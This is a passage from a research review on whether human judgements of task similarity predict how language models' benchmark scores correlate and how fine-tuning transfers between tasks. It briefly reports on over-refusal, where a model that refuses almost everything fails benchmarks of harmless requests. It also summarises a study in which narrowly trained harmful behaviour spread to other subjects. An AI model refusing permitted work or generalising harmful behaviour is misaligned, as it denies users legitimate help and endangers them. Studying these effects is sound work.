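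Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory. In the simplest analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns's preferred analysis includes model size and rescales the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship between ability and accuracy. In that analysis, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. The split was almost the same, at 41% and 37%, when Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out, so the rescaling seems to have broken up the large factor. The preferred analysis also allows its factors to correlate with each other, and a general factor can show up in those correlations instead of as a single large factor.

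In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed how over 4,000 models from the same public leaderboard answered individual questions from six benchmarks. They compared six possible factor structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Scores on the general factor rose steadily with model size, even after they controlled for who had submitted a model and how its developers had tuned it. Scores on most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly changed with size. The main exception was the factor for MMLU-Pro, perhaps because larger models can store more facts.

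These samples provide less evidence than their size suggests. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the leaderboard are fine-tuned, compressed or merged variants of a few base models. A thousand variants of one model provide much less evidence than a thousand separately trained models. Krumdick and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using 65 models from 26 organisations, but that is a small sample by the standards of human testing. Benchmarks overlap too. The 163 tasks in WILD come from only 27 datasets, and many are multiple-choice tests, so a model that handles that format badly will lose marks on all of those tests.

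Developers also train their models on much of the same web text, but they differ in how much of it they use and how carefully they filter it. Those differences, unlike the text all the models share, can make one model score higher than another on many tasks at once. None of these explanations requires training transfer.

### Do the remaining factors follow human categories?

Some of the evidence suggests that they do. The highest correlation Kearns found, 0.93, was between two tasks that look very much alike, answering questions about a table of penguins and answering questions about a list of coloured objects. Both involve looking up the attributes of listed items. One of the lowest, 0.11, was between judging whether statements about sport are plausible and working out who is telling the truth in a chain of claims. But Kearns picked these pairs after seeing the correlations, and nobody rated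 how similar the 19 tasks were. Model size also predicted performance on the truth-telling task less well than on any other, so that task may be bad at separating strong models from weak ones.

Haznitrama and colleagues came closer to a real test, because they chose pairs of tests that they thought required the same ability. They gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three tasks adapted from psychology:

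- Visual pattern puzzles had a correlation of 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, which also consists of visual puzzles.
- A search for tokens hidden in boxes had a correlation of 0.43 with answering questions about a long text that the model receives one word at a time.
- Sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing had a correlation of 0.24 with a test of switching between tasks.

Only the first of these correlations was statistically significant, and it was calculated from just the six models that had ARC-AGI-2 scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 and none of the others reached 10%, so one model accounts for much of the correlation. Still, scores on the puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks, so the general factor can't easily explain the result. The pair of tasks that looks most alike had the highest correlation, and the two pairs that are alike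 only in how a psychologist would describe the ability they test had much lower ones.

Categories from research on human intelligence have not worked well either. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort benchmarks into reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. According to Kearns, they could not get an acceptable fit. The version that did fit had only the general factor and one that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge.

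Krakauer removed the general factor from the five benchmarks' scores. In what remained, school mathematics correlated with programming (0.53) and competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59), whereas most people would have grouped the two mathematics tests together.

Krakauer's ten leftover correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. Most of this follows from the arithmetic. After subtracting a factor that weights five benchmarks about equally, each model's leftovers add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own general level on one test must be below it on others. If the leftovers vary by similar amounts, this alone produces an average correlation of −1/4. Krakauer instead interprets the negative correlations as specialisation that the general factor had hidden.

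The two positive pairs stand out, but they may reflect similar difficulty rather than similar content. School mathematics and HumanEval are the easier tests, and competition mathematics and GPQA are the harder ones. An easy test separates weak models from average ones but doesn't distinguish among better models, while a hard test mostly separates strong models from each other. Scores on two tests of similar difficulty can therefore correlate even if the tests have nothing else in common. Kearns's factors fit this explanation, since each of the three largest begins to rise at a larger model size than the one before. The pairs also aren't stable over time. Competition mathematics and GPQA had a leftover correlation of 0.92 among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 0.13 among those from the following six months.

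### When one label covers several abilities

Labels can also mislead people about tests of how models behave. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor accounted for 47% of the variation, far less than in the studies of ability, and three accounted for 77%. Five of the benchmarks were labeled "harm refusal", meaning they test whether a model turns down harmful requests, but those five were divided among all three factors.

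| Benchmark | Label | Factor | Marking method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harm refusal | Refusal strictness | Language model |
| SORRY-Bench | Harm refusal | Refusal strictness | Language model |
| AHB | Harm refusal | Refusal strictness | Language model |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Refusal strictness (reversed) | Language model |
| Do-Not-Answer | Harm refusal | Truthfulness | Classifier |
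| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Truthfulness | Text-similarity score |
| AdvBench | Harm refusal | Contextual harm | Phrase matching |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Contextual harm | Phrase matching |

The factors match the scoring methods better than the labels. A language model judges all four benchmarks in the first factor, and the only two benchmarks scored by searching for set phrases are both in the third. The split may therefore reflect how researchers scored the answers as much as how the models behaved. Eight benchmarks are too few to separate these explanations, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three.

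The negative correlations are easier to interpret. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, but between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and models score well by answering them. A model that refuses almost everything does well on the first two tests and badly on the third. People who rated the requests by how similar they look would get this wrong, since all three sets sound dangerous, but they could easily get it right by asking what an overcautious model would do.

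Even the questions within a benchmark don't belong together as clearly as its name suggests. Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks and refitted their structures, and the more flexible ones still fitted well. Some benchmark-specific performance also depended on how developers had tuned the models. Models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the part specific to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. They tended to do worse on the part specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, though that result was less reliable. People might think both tests measure how carefully a model reads.

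### Choosing between models of similar strength

These correlations weaken over a narrow range, as does the link between task length and difficulty. Someone choosing a chatbot usually compares only a few of the best models. These differ less on the general factor than models in the full samples do, and task similarity matters more among them.

Suppose again that every benchmark has a loading of 0.87, but that the models being compared vary only a third as much in general ability as the full sample does. If everything else varies as much as before, the correlation between two dissimilar benchmarks falls from 0.76 to 0.26. For two similar benchmarks that share half of their remaining variation, it falls from 0.88 to 0.63. Similarity therefore adds 0.37 to the correlation among these models, which are closer in ability, compared with 0.12 in the full sample.

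Rankings at the top of the leaderboard seem to depend heavily on things other than general ability. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of by leaderboard score, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.86 overall, but only one of the models in the top 1% of the leaderboard stayed in the top 1%.

The business owner can therefore assume that a chatbot near the top of most benchmarks will write better emails than one near the bottom. Benchmark rankings are much less useful for choosing between two leading chatbots, and a trial on a closely related task is a better guide. But even that trial can be misleading, because a chatbot can score very differently on closely related tasks, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

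### Predicting scores on new tasks

If a few factors account for most of the variation, researchers should be able to predict a model's score on a task without running the test. Kearns tried this by setting aside one of the 19 tasks at a time and using the weaker 80% of models to predict how the strongest 20% would do on it. Results on the other 18 tasks gave far better predictions than model size alone, which had an average squared error of 3.56 on the rescaled scores. The error was 1.47 with a method that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) and 1.16 with Kearns's own, but the difference between the two methods isn't statistically significant. The error of Kearns's method ranged from 0.08 for the questions about penguins, which closely resembled another of the tasks, to 5.88 for working out when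 someone could have gone somewhere.

Krumdick and colleagues predicted scores on many more tasks from much less information. They used a form of item response theory in which the chance p that a model answers a question correctly is given by

log(p / (1 − p)) = α(θ + k·s − δ)

Here θ is the model's general ability and δ is the question's difficulty. The narrower abilities are s, k is how much the question depends on each of them, and α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1 and a model's general ability exceeds the difficulty by 1, it has a 73% chance of answering correctly. If its narrower abilities add another 0.5, the chance rises to 82%.

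Krumdick and colleagues first fitted the formula to 55 models that had answered every question. They then gave a new model questions one at a time, using a program that picked the question whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty in its predictions. After 16 questions, the program could predict the new model's scores on 112 tasks the model had not attempted, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the error was below 6 points.

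With 16 questions, a simpler version that gives each model only a single overall ability did about as well as the full version. The narrower abilities became useful with more data, and with 128 questions the full version was more accurate on every task. So a rough estimate of a model's overall ability provides most of the accuracy, and knowing its particular strengths improves on that when there are more questions.

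Krumdick and colleagues also generally got better predictions for new tasks when they spread a fixed number of randomly chosen questions over more tasks, even though this left fewer questions for each. People likewise give more weight to varied examples, as in the similarity-coverage model of Osherson and colleagues, and this reasoning seems sound when applied to language models.

WILD leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krumdick and colleagues tested one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 16 tasks and saw no significant loss of accuracy when it used its reasoning. They acknowledge that most of their tasks are short and have clear right answers, so the method might work less well for long projects.

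A bigger problem for the business owner is that nobody has run 55 other models on the owner's client emails. The 112 tasks were new to the model under test, but the other 55 models had already done them, and the method used their results to determine which questions were difficult.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes ADeLe, a system designed for tasks that no model has tried. A language model follows written guidelines to rate each question on 18 scales of demand, such as how much specialised knowledge or logical reasoning it needs. The ratings depend only on the question, so ADeLe can rate a new task in advance and predict a model's success from how that model did on questions with similar demands. In tests with 15 models and 63 tasks, its predictions were better than those of methods based on embeddings,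 which measure how close texts are in meaning. The advantage was largest on new tasks and benchmarks.

ADeLe uses categories that people designed, so its success is evidence that human ideas about tasks can help predict what models will do. But its raters judge what each question requires and how much of it, which is more specific than judging overall similarity. Two questions on the same topic can get very different ratings.

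It is still unclear how these methods compare with ordinary human judgement. Krumdick and colleagues compared theirs only with other statistical methods, so an error of 7 points could be a large or small improvement on an experienced user's guess.

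## Does fine-tuning on one task improve the tasks that resemble it?

The surest way to find out whether training on one task improves another is to train a model on the first and test it on the second. Researchers who do this for many tasks put the results in a transfer matrix.

Researchers start with one model and a list of tasks, and test the model on each one. They then fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each task and test every copy on all the tasks. The results form a matrix with a row for each source task, which one copy trained on, and a column for each target task. The cell in row i and column j contains the gain g(i,j), the change in the score on task j after training on task i.

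Each row shows how training on one task affects every target, and each column shows which sources help one target. A developer with a particular target in mind needs the column. The diagonal cells, where source and target are the same, measure ordinary learning rather than transfer.

It helps to think of each gain as a sum of four parts:

g(i,j) = overall average + source effect + target effect + match

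Some source tasks help with almost everything, and some target tasks improve after almost any training. The match is the remaining help or harm that a particular source gives a particular target. Task similarity might predict the match, but it has little bearing on the other three parts.

### From images to language

In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) built an early matrix from 26 computer vision tasks, such as estimating how far away each surface in a room is. They had labels for every task on the same images, so no source task had better images than another. They trained one network per task and froze the part that turns an image into a list of numbers. They then trained a small add-on to do a second task from those numbers, with 8 to 120 times less data. If the add-on did well, the first network had already extracted the information needed for the second task.

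The researchers grouped the tasks by which other tasks each one helped, and the groups matched intuition. For example, tasks about three-dimensional shape fell into one group, and tasks about what a picture shows fell into another. The direction of transfer was less intuitive. Training a network on which way surfaces face helped it learn distance more than the reverse, even though anyone with a map of distances can work out which way each surface faces using simple calculus.

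Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Task2Vec*, tried to predict transfer without training on every pair of tasks. They described each of 1,460 image tasks by the parts of a fixed network that its answers depended on most, and counted two tasks as similar if they relied on the same parts. For species-identification tasks, this measure agreed fairly well with biological classification.

Achille and colleagues then used task similarity to choose a specialist network for each new task. On a set of only species tasks, the specialist trained on the most similar task had an error rate 43% higher than the best available specialist's, while a general-purpose network's was 30% higher. On a mixed set that also included clothing, the excess was 40% for the specialist chosen by similarity and 76% for the general-purpose network. Similarity could therefore distinguish animal tasks from clothing tasks,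 but it was a poor guide to which animals to train on. When they also favored specialists trained on more complex tasks, the excess error on the species tasks fell to 10%.

Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, trained the small model BERT on one of 33 language tasks and then on 1,000 examples of another. Tasks that involve answering questions about a passage gained most from other question-answering tasks. Their scores rose by an average of 63% of their original value with the best question-answering source, compared with 37% with the best text-classification source and 39% with the best source that labels individual words. Text-classification and word-labelling tasks also gained most from sources of their own kind.

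There were exceptions. When the source task also had only 1,000 examples, text-classification tasks gained more from question answering (37%) than from other text classification (24%). Training BERT to tag words as nouns or verbs produced large gains on DROP, a test that requires counting and arithmetic based on a passage. Vu and colleagues also defined their three classes by the kind of output BERT had to produce, so the classes may reflect answer format as much as similarities people would notice.

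BERT needed a second stage of training, on examples of the target task, before it could attempt that task, so every copy had learned how to answer by the time of the test. Current models can attempt a task from a written instruction, and researchers now usually skip the second stage and test them straight after training on the source task. The measured gain then includes any change in how the model answers, such as how much it writes, which labels it prefers, and whether the marker can recognise its answer.

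### A matrix for Llama 3.2 3B

Krishna, Naik and colleagues, in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, made a matrix of this newer kind with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. They fine-tuned nine copies on 10,000 examples each, using LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. For six of the sources, the changes in percentage points were:

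| Trained on | School maths | Arithmetic | Code | Flipkart reviews | Amazon reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | +35.2 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −17.5 | −10.2 | −1.8 |
| Arithmetic | +3.6 | +18.3 | +0.1 | −5.7 | −6.4 | +1.6 |
| Code | +9.4 | +2.1 | +7.8 | +7.4 | −3.7 | −0.3 |
| Flipkart reviews | +4.8 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +29.1 | +6.9 | +25.7 |
| Amazon reviews | +3.2 | +2.8 | +0.9 | −23.6 | +29.5 | +17.6 |
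| IMDB reviews | +3.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +22.0 | −0.4 | +40.0 |

Training on code raised the school mathematics score by 9.4 points, while training on arithmetic raised it by only 3.6, even though most people would probably say that school mathematics is more like arithmetic than like programming. Training on school mathematics didn't improve the code score, which fell by about 1 point, a change small enough to be chance.

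Training on IMDB film reviews raised the score on Flipkart reviews by 22 points, while training on Amazon product reviews lowered it by almost 24, even though Flipkart, like Amazon, is an online shop.

Krishna and colleagues conclude that similarity often fails to explain transfer, but their matrix gives some support to ordinary categories. Over the full matrix, training on a different dataset from the same domain raised scores by about 6 points on average, while training on a different domain left them about the same. Someone who knew only the domain labels would therefore have predicted transfer better than chance. But the same-domain average covers only ten cells, which range from −24 to +26, so some of those predictions would have been badly wrong.

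### Length, labels and format

Krishna and colleagues attribute the surprises mainly to statistical properties of the training data. They explain the code result by answer length. Worked solutions to school problems are long, and the code answers are closer to them in length than the short arithmetic answers are. A model that has learned to write more may work through more steps before giving a number.

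Answer length can't be the whole explanation. Training on any of the three sets of reviews also raised the school mathematics score, and Flipkart reviews helped more than arithmetic did, even though the answers in review datasets are short labels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that these models became more sensitive to the grammar of word problems. Both explanations are plausible, but the study has only nine source datasets, which differ in length, topic, grammar and format all at once. A better test of the length explanation would be to train one model on arithmetic problems with short answers and another on the same problems with long answers.

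Class balance is a stronger explanation for the reviews. About 81% of Flipkart's reviews are positive, so if the test has the same mix, a model that called every review positive would score about 81%. The original model scored 64% and the copy trained on IMDB scored 86%. Most of that gain could come from calling more reviews positive. Amazon's labels run from one to five stars in equal numbers, so training on them should bias a model much less toward positive predictions.

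Krishna and colleagues tested this by changing the mix of Flipkart reviews so that half were negative. The task and the subject stayed the same, but the gain on IMDB fell from 25.7 points to 6.4. They suggest that the model trained on the new mix learned to treat long reviews as negative, because negative reviews on Flipkart tend to be longer. Judging whether shop reviews resemble film reviews could not have predicted this drop.

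Some of the gains in the matrix aren't gains in ability. The toxicity test has two equally common answers, so guessing would score 50%, but the original model scored 38%. Training on one of the sentence-comparison tasks raised this by almost 13 points, to 51%. The model may only have learned to give one of the two permitted answers, so this gain is weak evidence of transfer between unlike tasks. Krishna and colleagues also tested a 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 with a few examples in its prompt. It beat the original 3-billion-weight model, which had no examples, on nine of the ten tests. The larger model's starting scores therefore probably understate what it could already do, and many kinds of training could raise them.

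They also used a method related to factor analysis to look for hidden abilities that could explain the matrix. They named the four largest components reasoning, sentiment, language understanding and arithmetic with large numbers, which together account for about 75% of the variation. But the calculation used only 11 models and 10 tests, and the four largest components of a table of random numbers that size would typically account for about as much.

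Some of the figures are inconsistent too. The Flipkart-trained model's toxicity score is 49.1% in the main matrix but 39.1% in the comparison with the rebalanced version, so rebalancing raised the score by either 1 point or 11, depending on which figure is used. The Amazon-trained model scores 40% on Flipkart in the main matrix but 16% in an experiment on wrong labels. A change in set-up might explain this, but the gap is as large as many of the effects under discussion.

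The matrix is therefore good evidence that tasks labelled "sentiment" can differ in ways that affect transfer, but weak evidence about which properties affect transfer in general. It also covers only one small model.

*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) includes much larger models, among them GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, though all are well behind the leading models of late 2026. Its four tasks are all about materials. Two require a number, and two require a category or a fact. Training GPT-4.1 to predict one electrical property halved its typical error on the other, from 16 to 7.9. Training on the numerical tasks did little for the other two tasks, and vice versa, so a shared subject alone wasn't enough for transfer. But the two numerical tasks are alike in both content and answer format, so the experiment can't separate the effects of content and format.

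### The same task in another language

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested a coarser kind of similarity that people would hardly dispute, the same task in a different language. They fine-tuned each of nine models separately on each of the 44 combinations of four benchmarks and 11 languages. No question used for training in one language appeared in a test in another.

Training on a task raised scores on the same task in other languages by 1.25 points on average. Scores on other tasks rose by 0.81 points in the same language and 0.78 in other languages. Training on the same task was also less likely to lower the target score by a point or more, doing so in 7.1% of cases, compared with 11.4% for other tasks in the same language and 9.5% for other tasks in other languages.

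So the human category "same task" carries some information about transfer. How much depends heavily on the target:

| Target | Gain from the same task in other languages | Gain from other tasks in the same language |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | +0.41 | +0.03 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | −0.03 | +0.52 |
| Global-MMLU (general knowledge) | +0.69 | +2.78 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +3.91 | −0.10 |

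The advantage of training on the same task comes entirely from TruthfulQA. Without TruthfulQA as a target, training on the same task produces an average gain of 0.36 points, compared with 1.11 for training on other tasks. TruthfulQA was the only benchmark on which the models trained on full questions and written answers. On the other three, they trained only on the letter of the right option. This difference may partly explain TruthfulQA's large gains between languages.

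Fine-tuning on other tasks improved performance on the general-knowledge test four times as much as fine-tuning on the same test in other languages. The test had the fewest training examples, about 200 compared with 300 for the others, but that difference seems too small to explain the result.

Transfer between science questions and general knowledge was mostly one-way. Training on science questions raised the general-knowledge score by 3.09 points, while training on general knowledge raised the science score by only 0.14. A similarity score that is the same in both directions, even one chosen to fit these results, could explain at most 29% of the variation in the 12 gains between different tasks (a correlation of 0.54).

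A different statistical breakdown helps explain why. In transfer between tasks in the same language, the choice of test task accounted for 49% of the variation in gains, and the choice of training task for only 2%. Which test tasks benefited most from a given training task also varied widely between models. Someone who doesn't know which model is being used can predict only the part of transfer that models have in common, and here that part seems to be small.

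The distinction between task and subject also matters for bad behaviour. Models that learn to give harmful answers in one narrow area can start to behave badly in others. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) measured this spread in three open models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The bad behaviour carried over well to new subjects when the kind of task stayed the same, but much less when the task changed. People's idea of "the same kind of task" was therefore a useful guide to where the behaviour spread in this study, although the finding concerns what models are inclined to do rather than what they can do.

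### Does similar text produce larger gains?

In the largest of these studies, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models from 12 base models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, using ten datasets. They measured the similarity between each training set and each test by computer, using BERTScore, which matches the words of one text to their closest counterparts in another. This score had a correlation of 0.112 with the average gain, so text similarity accounted for just over 1% of the variation in that gain.

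Ten datasets and 12 benchmarks give about 120 pairs. If we treat the pairs as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.29, so a modest relationship is still possible.

Yet the same experiments show that topic matters. The two mathematics datasets particularly helped on mathematics tests, and code datasets helped on programming tests. One likely reason the correlation missed this is that it mixed the effect of similarity with how much each dataset helped overall and how much each test improved overall. Two general-purpose datasets, Alpaca and UltraChat, improved most scores, while FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, lowered most of them. A dataset that raises every score by 5 points helps even on the tests it least resembles. Subtracting each dataset's and each test's average gain before computing the correlation would test similarity more fairly.

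Harada and colleagues found that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was a better predictor. Models generally gained more from training data with lower perplexity. Perplexity depends on the model's earlier training, so people can't judge it just by comparing two tasks.

Text similarity can predict transfer better when datasets have a common origin. Vu and colleagues ranked 32 sources for each target by the similarity of their texts, as measured with BERT. For question answering, where many datasets draw on Wikipedia, the source that helped most ranked 7th on average. For text classification, where the texts are more varied, it ranked 13th, and choosing the largest dataset would have worked better. A measure based on which of BERT's weights mattered for each task ranked the best source about 6th in both cases.

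Krishna and colleagues also compared texts by style and by meaning. Fine-tuning on one of the sentence-comparison datasets didn't help with the school mathematics problems, although the two were very similar. Fine-tuning on Flipkart reviews did, despite their very different style.

These are failures of text measures, not of human judgement. The sum 38 + 47 shares almost no words with a story about buying apples, but most people would see that both need addition. Conversely, a request to summarise an email and a request to answer it can contain exactly the same email, but a business owner knows that they are different jobs.

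### People and models learning the same facts

In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland (2025) taught people and models the same invented ranking of five famous Americans, including Einstein and Elvis Presley, by how well they play chess. Learners saw only statements about neighbours in the ranking, always with the two names in the same order, and had to say whether each statement was true or false. The test then included reversed statements and comparisons between people further apart in the ranking.

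Han and McClelland fine-tuned three open models with 67 to 70 billion parameters on statements such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein" until the models got every training statement right. The models did no better than chance on reversed versions such as "Einstein is worse at chess than Lincoln", which mean the same thing and which people would probably consider very similar to the originals. The 54 people who had learned the original statements did well on the reversed ones, and got about 86% to 90% of the whole test right.

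The comparison favours people somewhat, because Han and McClelland excluded 18 participants who had not learned the original statements well enough. The training was also unusual, with 75 passes over the same ten sentences. But the models could do the reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B answered almost perfectly when its prompt included the whole ranking. Many of the people worked out such a ranking themselves while learning, but fine-tuning didn't lead the models to do the same.

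This experiment tested the learning of facts, and skills may transfer differently. But it shows that a model can correctly answer every question it trained on and still fail a question that people regard as the same.

### The missing comparison

No study appears to have asked people how similar tasks are and then correlated their answers with measured transfer between each pair of tasks, though several studies come close.

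Dymkiewicz and colleagues compared transfer between languages with a measure of grammatical distance based on linguists' descriptions. Models transferred a task better between languages with more similar grammar (rank correlation −0.61). This measure, a form of expert judgement, predicted transfer much better than text similarity did in the study by Harada and colleagues. But linguists have spent generations working out which features of grammar to compare, and nobody has an equally detailed description of tasks.

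In *Verified experience improves materials prediction with large language models* (2026), researchers judged in advance which other task should help with each task and which was unrelated, based on the tasks' meaning and output format. When the model also had fixed reference material to work from, examples from the relevant task lowered its error on four properties of materials by between 13% and 55% compared with examples from the unrelated task. Without the reference material, the results were mixed. The model was consulting stored examples, so these results aren't evidence about what fine-tuning would do.

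In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning read descriptions of benchmarks and predicted a model's accuracy on them. Their 140 predictions correlated at 0.40 with the real scores. The average error was 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 points from always guessing the mean. This suggests that even specialists have only a rough sense of which tasks models do well, though the students were predicting scores rather than transfer.

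The missing study would be fairly inexpensive because other researchers have already trained the models. The 33 tasks that Vu and colleagues used make 1,056 ordered pairs, and Dymkiewicz and colleagues have published the result for every cell of their grid. Researchers would only need to describe the tasks to people and ask how much training a model on one task would help it with another, in each direction.

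## Does transfer follow the topic of a problem or the method that solves it?

Two mathematics problems can be similar in their topic or in the method that solves them. Topic and method usually go together in textbooks, because a chapter on probability mostly teaches methods that suit probability. To find out which kind of similarity makes training transfer, researchers need problems that share only a topic or only a method.

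Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues built such a set for an experiment in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (October 2026), combining two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting), with two methods. Invariant reasoning looks for a quantity that stays the same while other things change. Double counting counts one collection in two ways and compares the results. The problems below are simple illustrations and don't come from the dataset.

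| | Combinatorics | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant reasoning | You write the numbers 1 to 10 on a board and keep replacing two of them with their sum. The last number must be 55, because the total never changes. | A gambler with £3 bets £1 at a time on fair coin flips until reaching £10 or going broke. The chance of reaching £10 is 3/10, because the gambler's expected money never changes. |
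| Double counting | Ten people all shake hands with each other. Each shakes nine hands, which makes 90, but this counts every handshake twice, so there are 45. | Twenty pupils fill four clubs of ten. The clubs have 40 memberships, so the pupils must have 40 too, and a pupil picked at random belongs to two clubs on average. |

A second design combined the topics of number theory and geometry with two other methods. The complement method counts the unwanted cases and subtracts them from the total. For example, 14 of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 7, so 86 are not. The pigeonhole method uses the fact that if there are more items than boxes, some box must hold at least two. If you put five points in a square with 2 cm sides and divide it into four equal squares, two of the points must share a small square, so they are at most about 1.4 cm apart.

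### Why the target rotates

The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on worked solutions from only one combination of topic and method, then tested it on others. For example, if the target is probability problems that call for invariants, the same-method source is combinatorics problems that call for invariants, and the same-topic source is probability problems that call for double counting.

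With only one target, the same-method source might win just because its problems happened to be better written. So each of the four combinations takes a turn as the target. We can see what this achieves by splitting the gain from training on source i and testing on target j into the same four parts as before:

g(i,j) = m + s(i) + t(j) + w(i,j)

In order, these are the overall average, the source effect, the target effect and the match. Subtracting the same-topic gain from the same-method gain removes m and t, because both sources have the same target. Differences between the sources remain. If P and C stand for the topics, and I and D for the methods, they are:

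| Target | Same-method source | Same-topic source | Remaining source effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI | CI | PD | s(CI) − s(PD) |
| CI | PI | CD | s(PI) − s(CD) |
| PD | CD | PI | s(CD) − s(PI) |
| CD | PD | CI | s(PD) − s(CI) |

Every source appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the last column adds up to zero. If the PI solutions were good enough to raise every score by an extra 10 points, they would add 10 to the comparison on CI and subtract 10 from the comparison on PD, leaving the average over the four targets unchanged. That average reflects only the difference between the average match for pairs that share a method and the average match for pairs that share a topic.

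### Same method beats same topic

The experiment used five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, none newer than 2025, and trained each three times with different random seeds. In the table below, the first three columns of figures give the average percentage of correct answers in the first design. The last two give the advantage of same-method training in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

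| Model | Before training | Same method | Same topic | Advantage, first design | Advantage, second design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 32.6 | 42.5 | 26.3 | 16.2 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 2.0 | 19.3 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 14.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.7 | 13.2 | 4.1 | 9.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.8 | 11.7 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 13.0 |

Models scored higher after same-method training than after same-topic training, by an average of 10.8 points in the first design and 14.3 in the second. This held in all 40 combinations of model and target, though these are not 40 independent tests, because all five models trained on the same eight sets of problems. A single ranking of the sources from good to bad can't explain the results, because the better source depended on the target. On combinatorics problems that call for invariants, Llama scored 25.7% after training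 on PI and 6.4% after training on CD. On probability problems that call for double counting, it scored 6.8% after PI and 12.2% after CD.

The advantage also grew with more training data, from 7.5 points with 150 examples to 11.4 with 450, though the researchers trained each model only once at each size. Same-topic training improved scores by only about 2 points regardless of the number of examples. Results were similar when the researchers trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, except that Mistral's training failed.

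Four of the models got almost nothing right at the start. Goudarzi and colleagues note that this may be partly due to the prompt and how they extracted answers, so some of the gains probably come from learning to state an answer clearly. The models could learn that from either source, so it probably matters less for comparing the two sources.

Qwen is more informative because it could already solve many of the problems. Same-topic training lowered its average score by 6.3 points in the first design and 11.7 in the second. In the second design, the whole loss came from pigeonhole problems. Training on complement solutions cut Qwen's score on them from 49.0% to 29.2% in number theory and from 65.5% to 36.7% in geometry. Same-method training didn't help much with these problems, raising the number theory score to 53.2% and lowering the geometry score to 61.8%. It came out ahead on them almost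 entirely because same-topic training did so much harm. Perhaps Qwen learned to use the complement method where it didn't fit, but the researchers scored only final answers, so the results don't show which methods it used.

The researchers also don't report how well a model does on a target after training on a source that shares neither the target's topic nor its method. Without that figure, we can't tell whether a shared topic helps a little or not at all.

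### Resemblance pointed the wrong way

To see whether same-method problems simply looked more like the target, the researchers took each target problem and found the most similar problem in each source. They measured similarity by embeddings and by shared words, with rarer words counting for more. By both measures, the same-topic source was closer on average:

| Design | Measure | Same topic | Same method |
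|---|---|---|---|
| First | Embeddings | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| First | Shared words | 0.260 | 0.232 |
| Second | Embeddings | 0.727 | 0.544 |
| Second | Shared words | 0.306 | 0.116 |

The gap is small in the first design, and combinatorics problems that call for invariants are an exception. For these, the most similar problem was more often in the same-method source (53% against 47%). Same-method training also had its largest advantage on this target, 19.5 points, so resemblance may have contributed there. The second design is stronger evidence because its same-topic problems were much more similar to the target and still transferred worse.

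These measures compare text, though, and are bad at detecting mathematical likeness. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) tested whether two embedding models could find equivalents of 500 competition problems among 117,088 candidates. When the equivalent problem was heavily disguised, neither model ever ranked it first. Both usually ranked a decoy with similar wording but different mathematics above it. In one case the decoy was identical to the original except for a reversed inequality sign. A mathematician could easily tell that reversing the sign had changed the problem, so low similarity scores between problems solved by the same method don't mean that people would consider them unlike.

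*MathNet* (Alshammari et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds of similarity between math problems. Two problems can be the same problem in different notation, they can be solved by the same idea or proof strategy, or they can share only an area of mathematics. The experiment by Goudarzi and colleagues compares the second kind with the third.

### Is it the method or the way the solutions are written?

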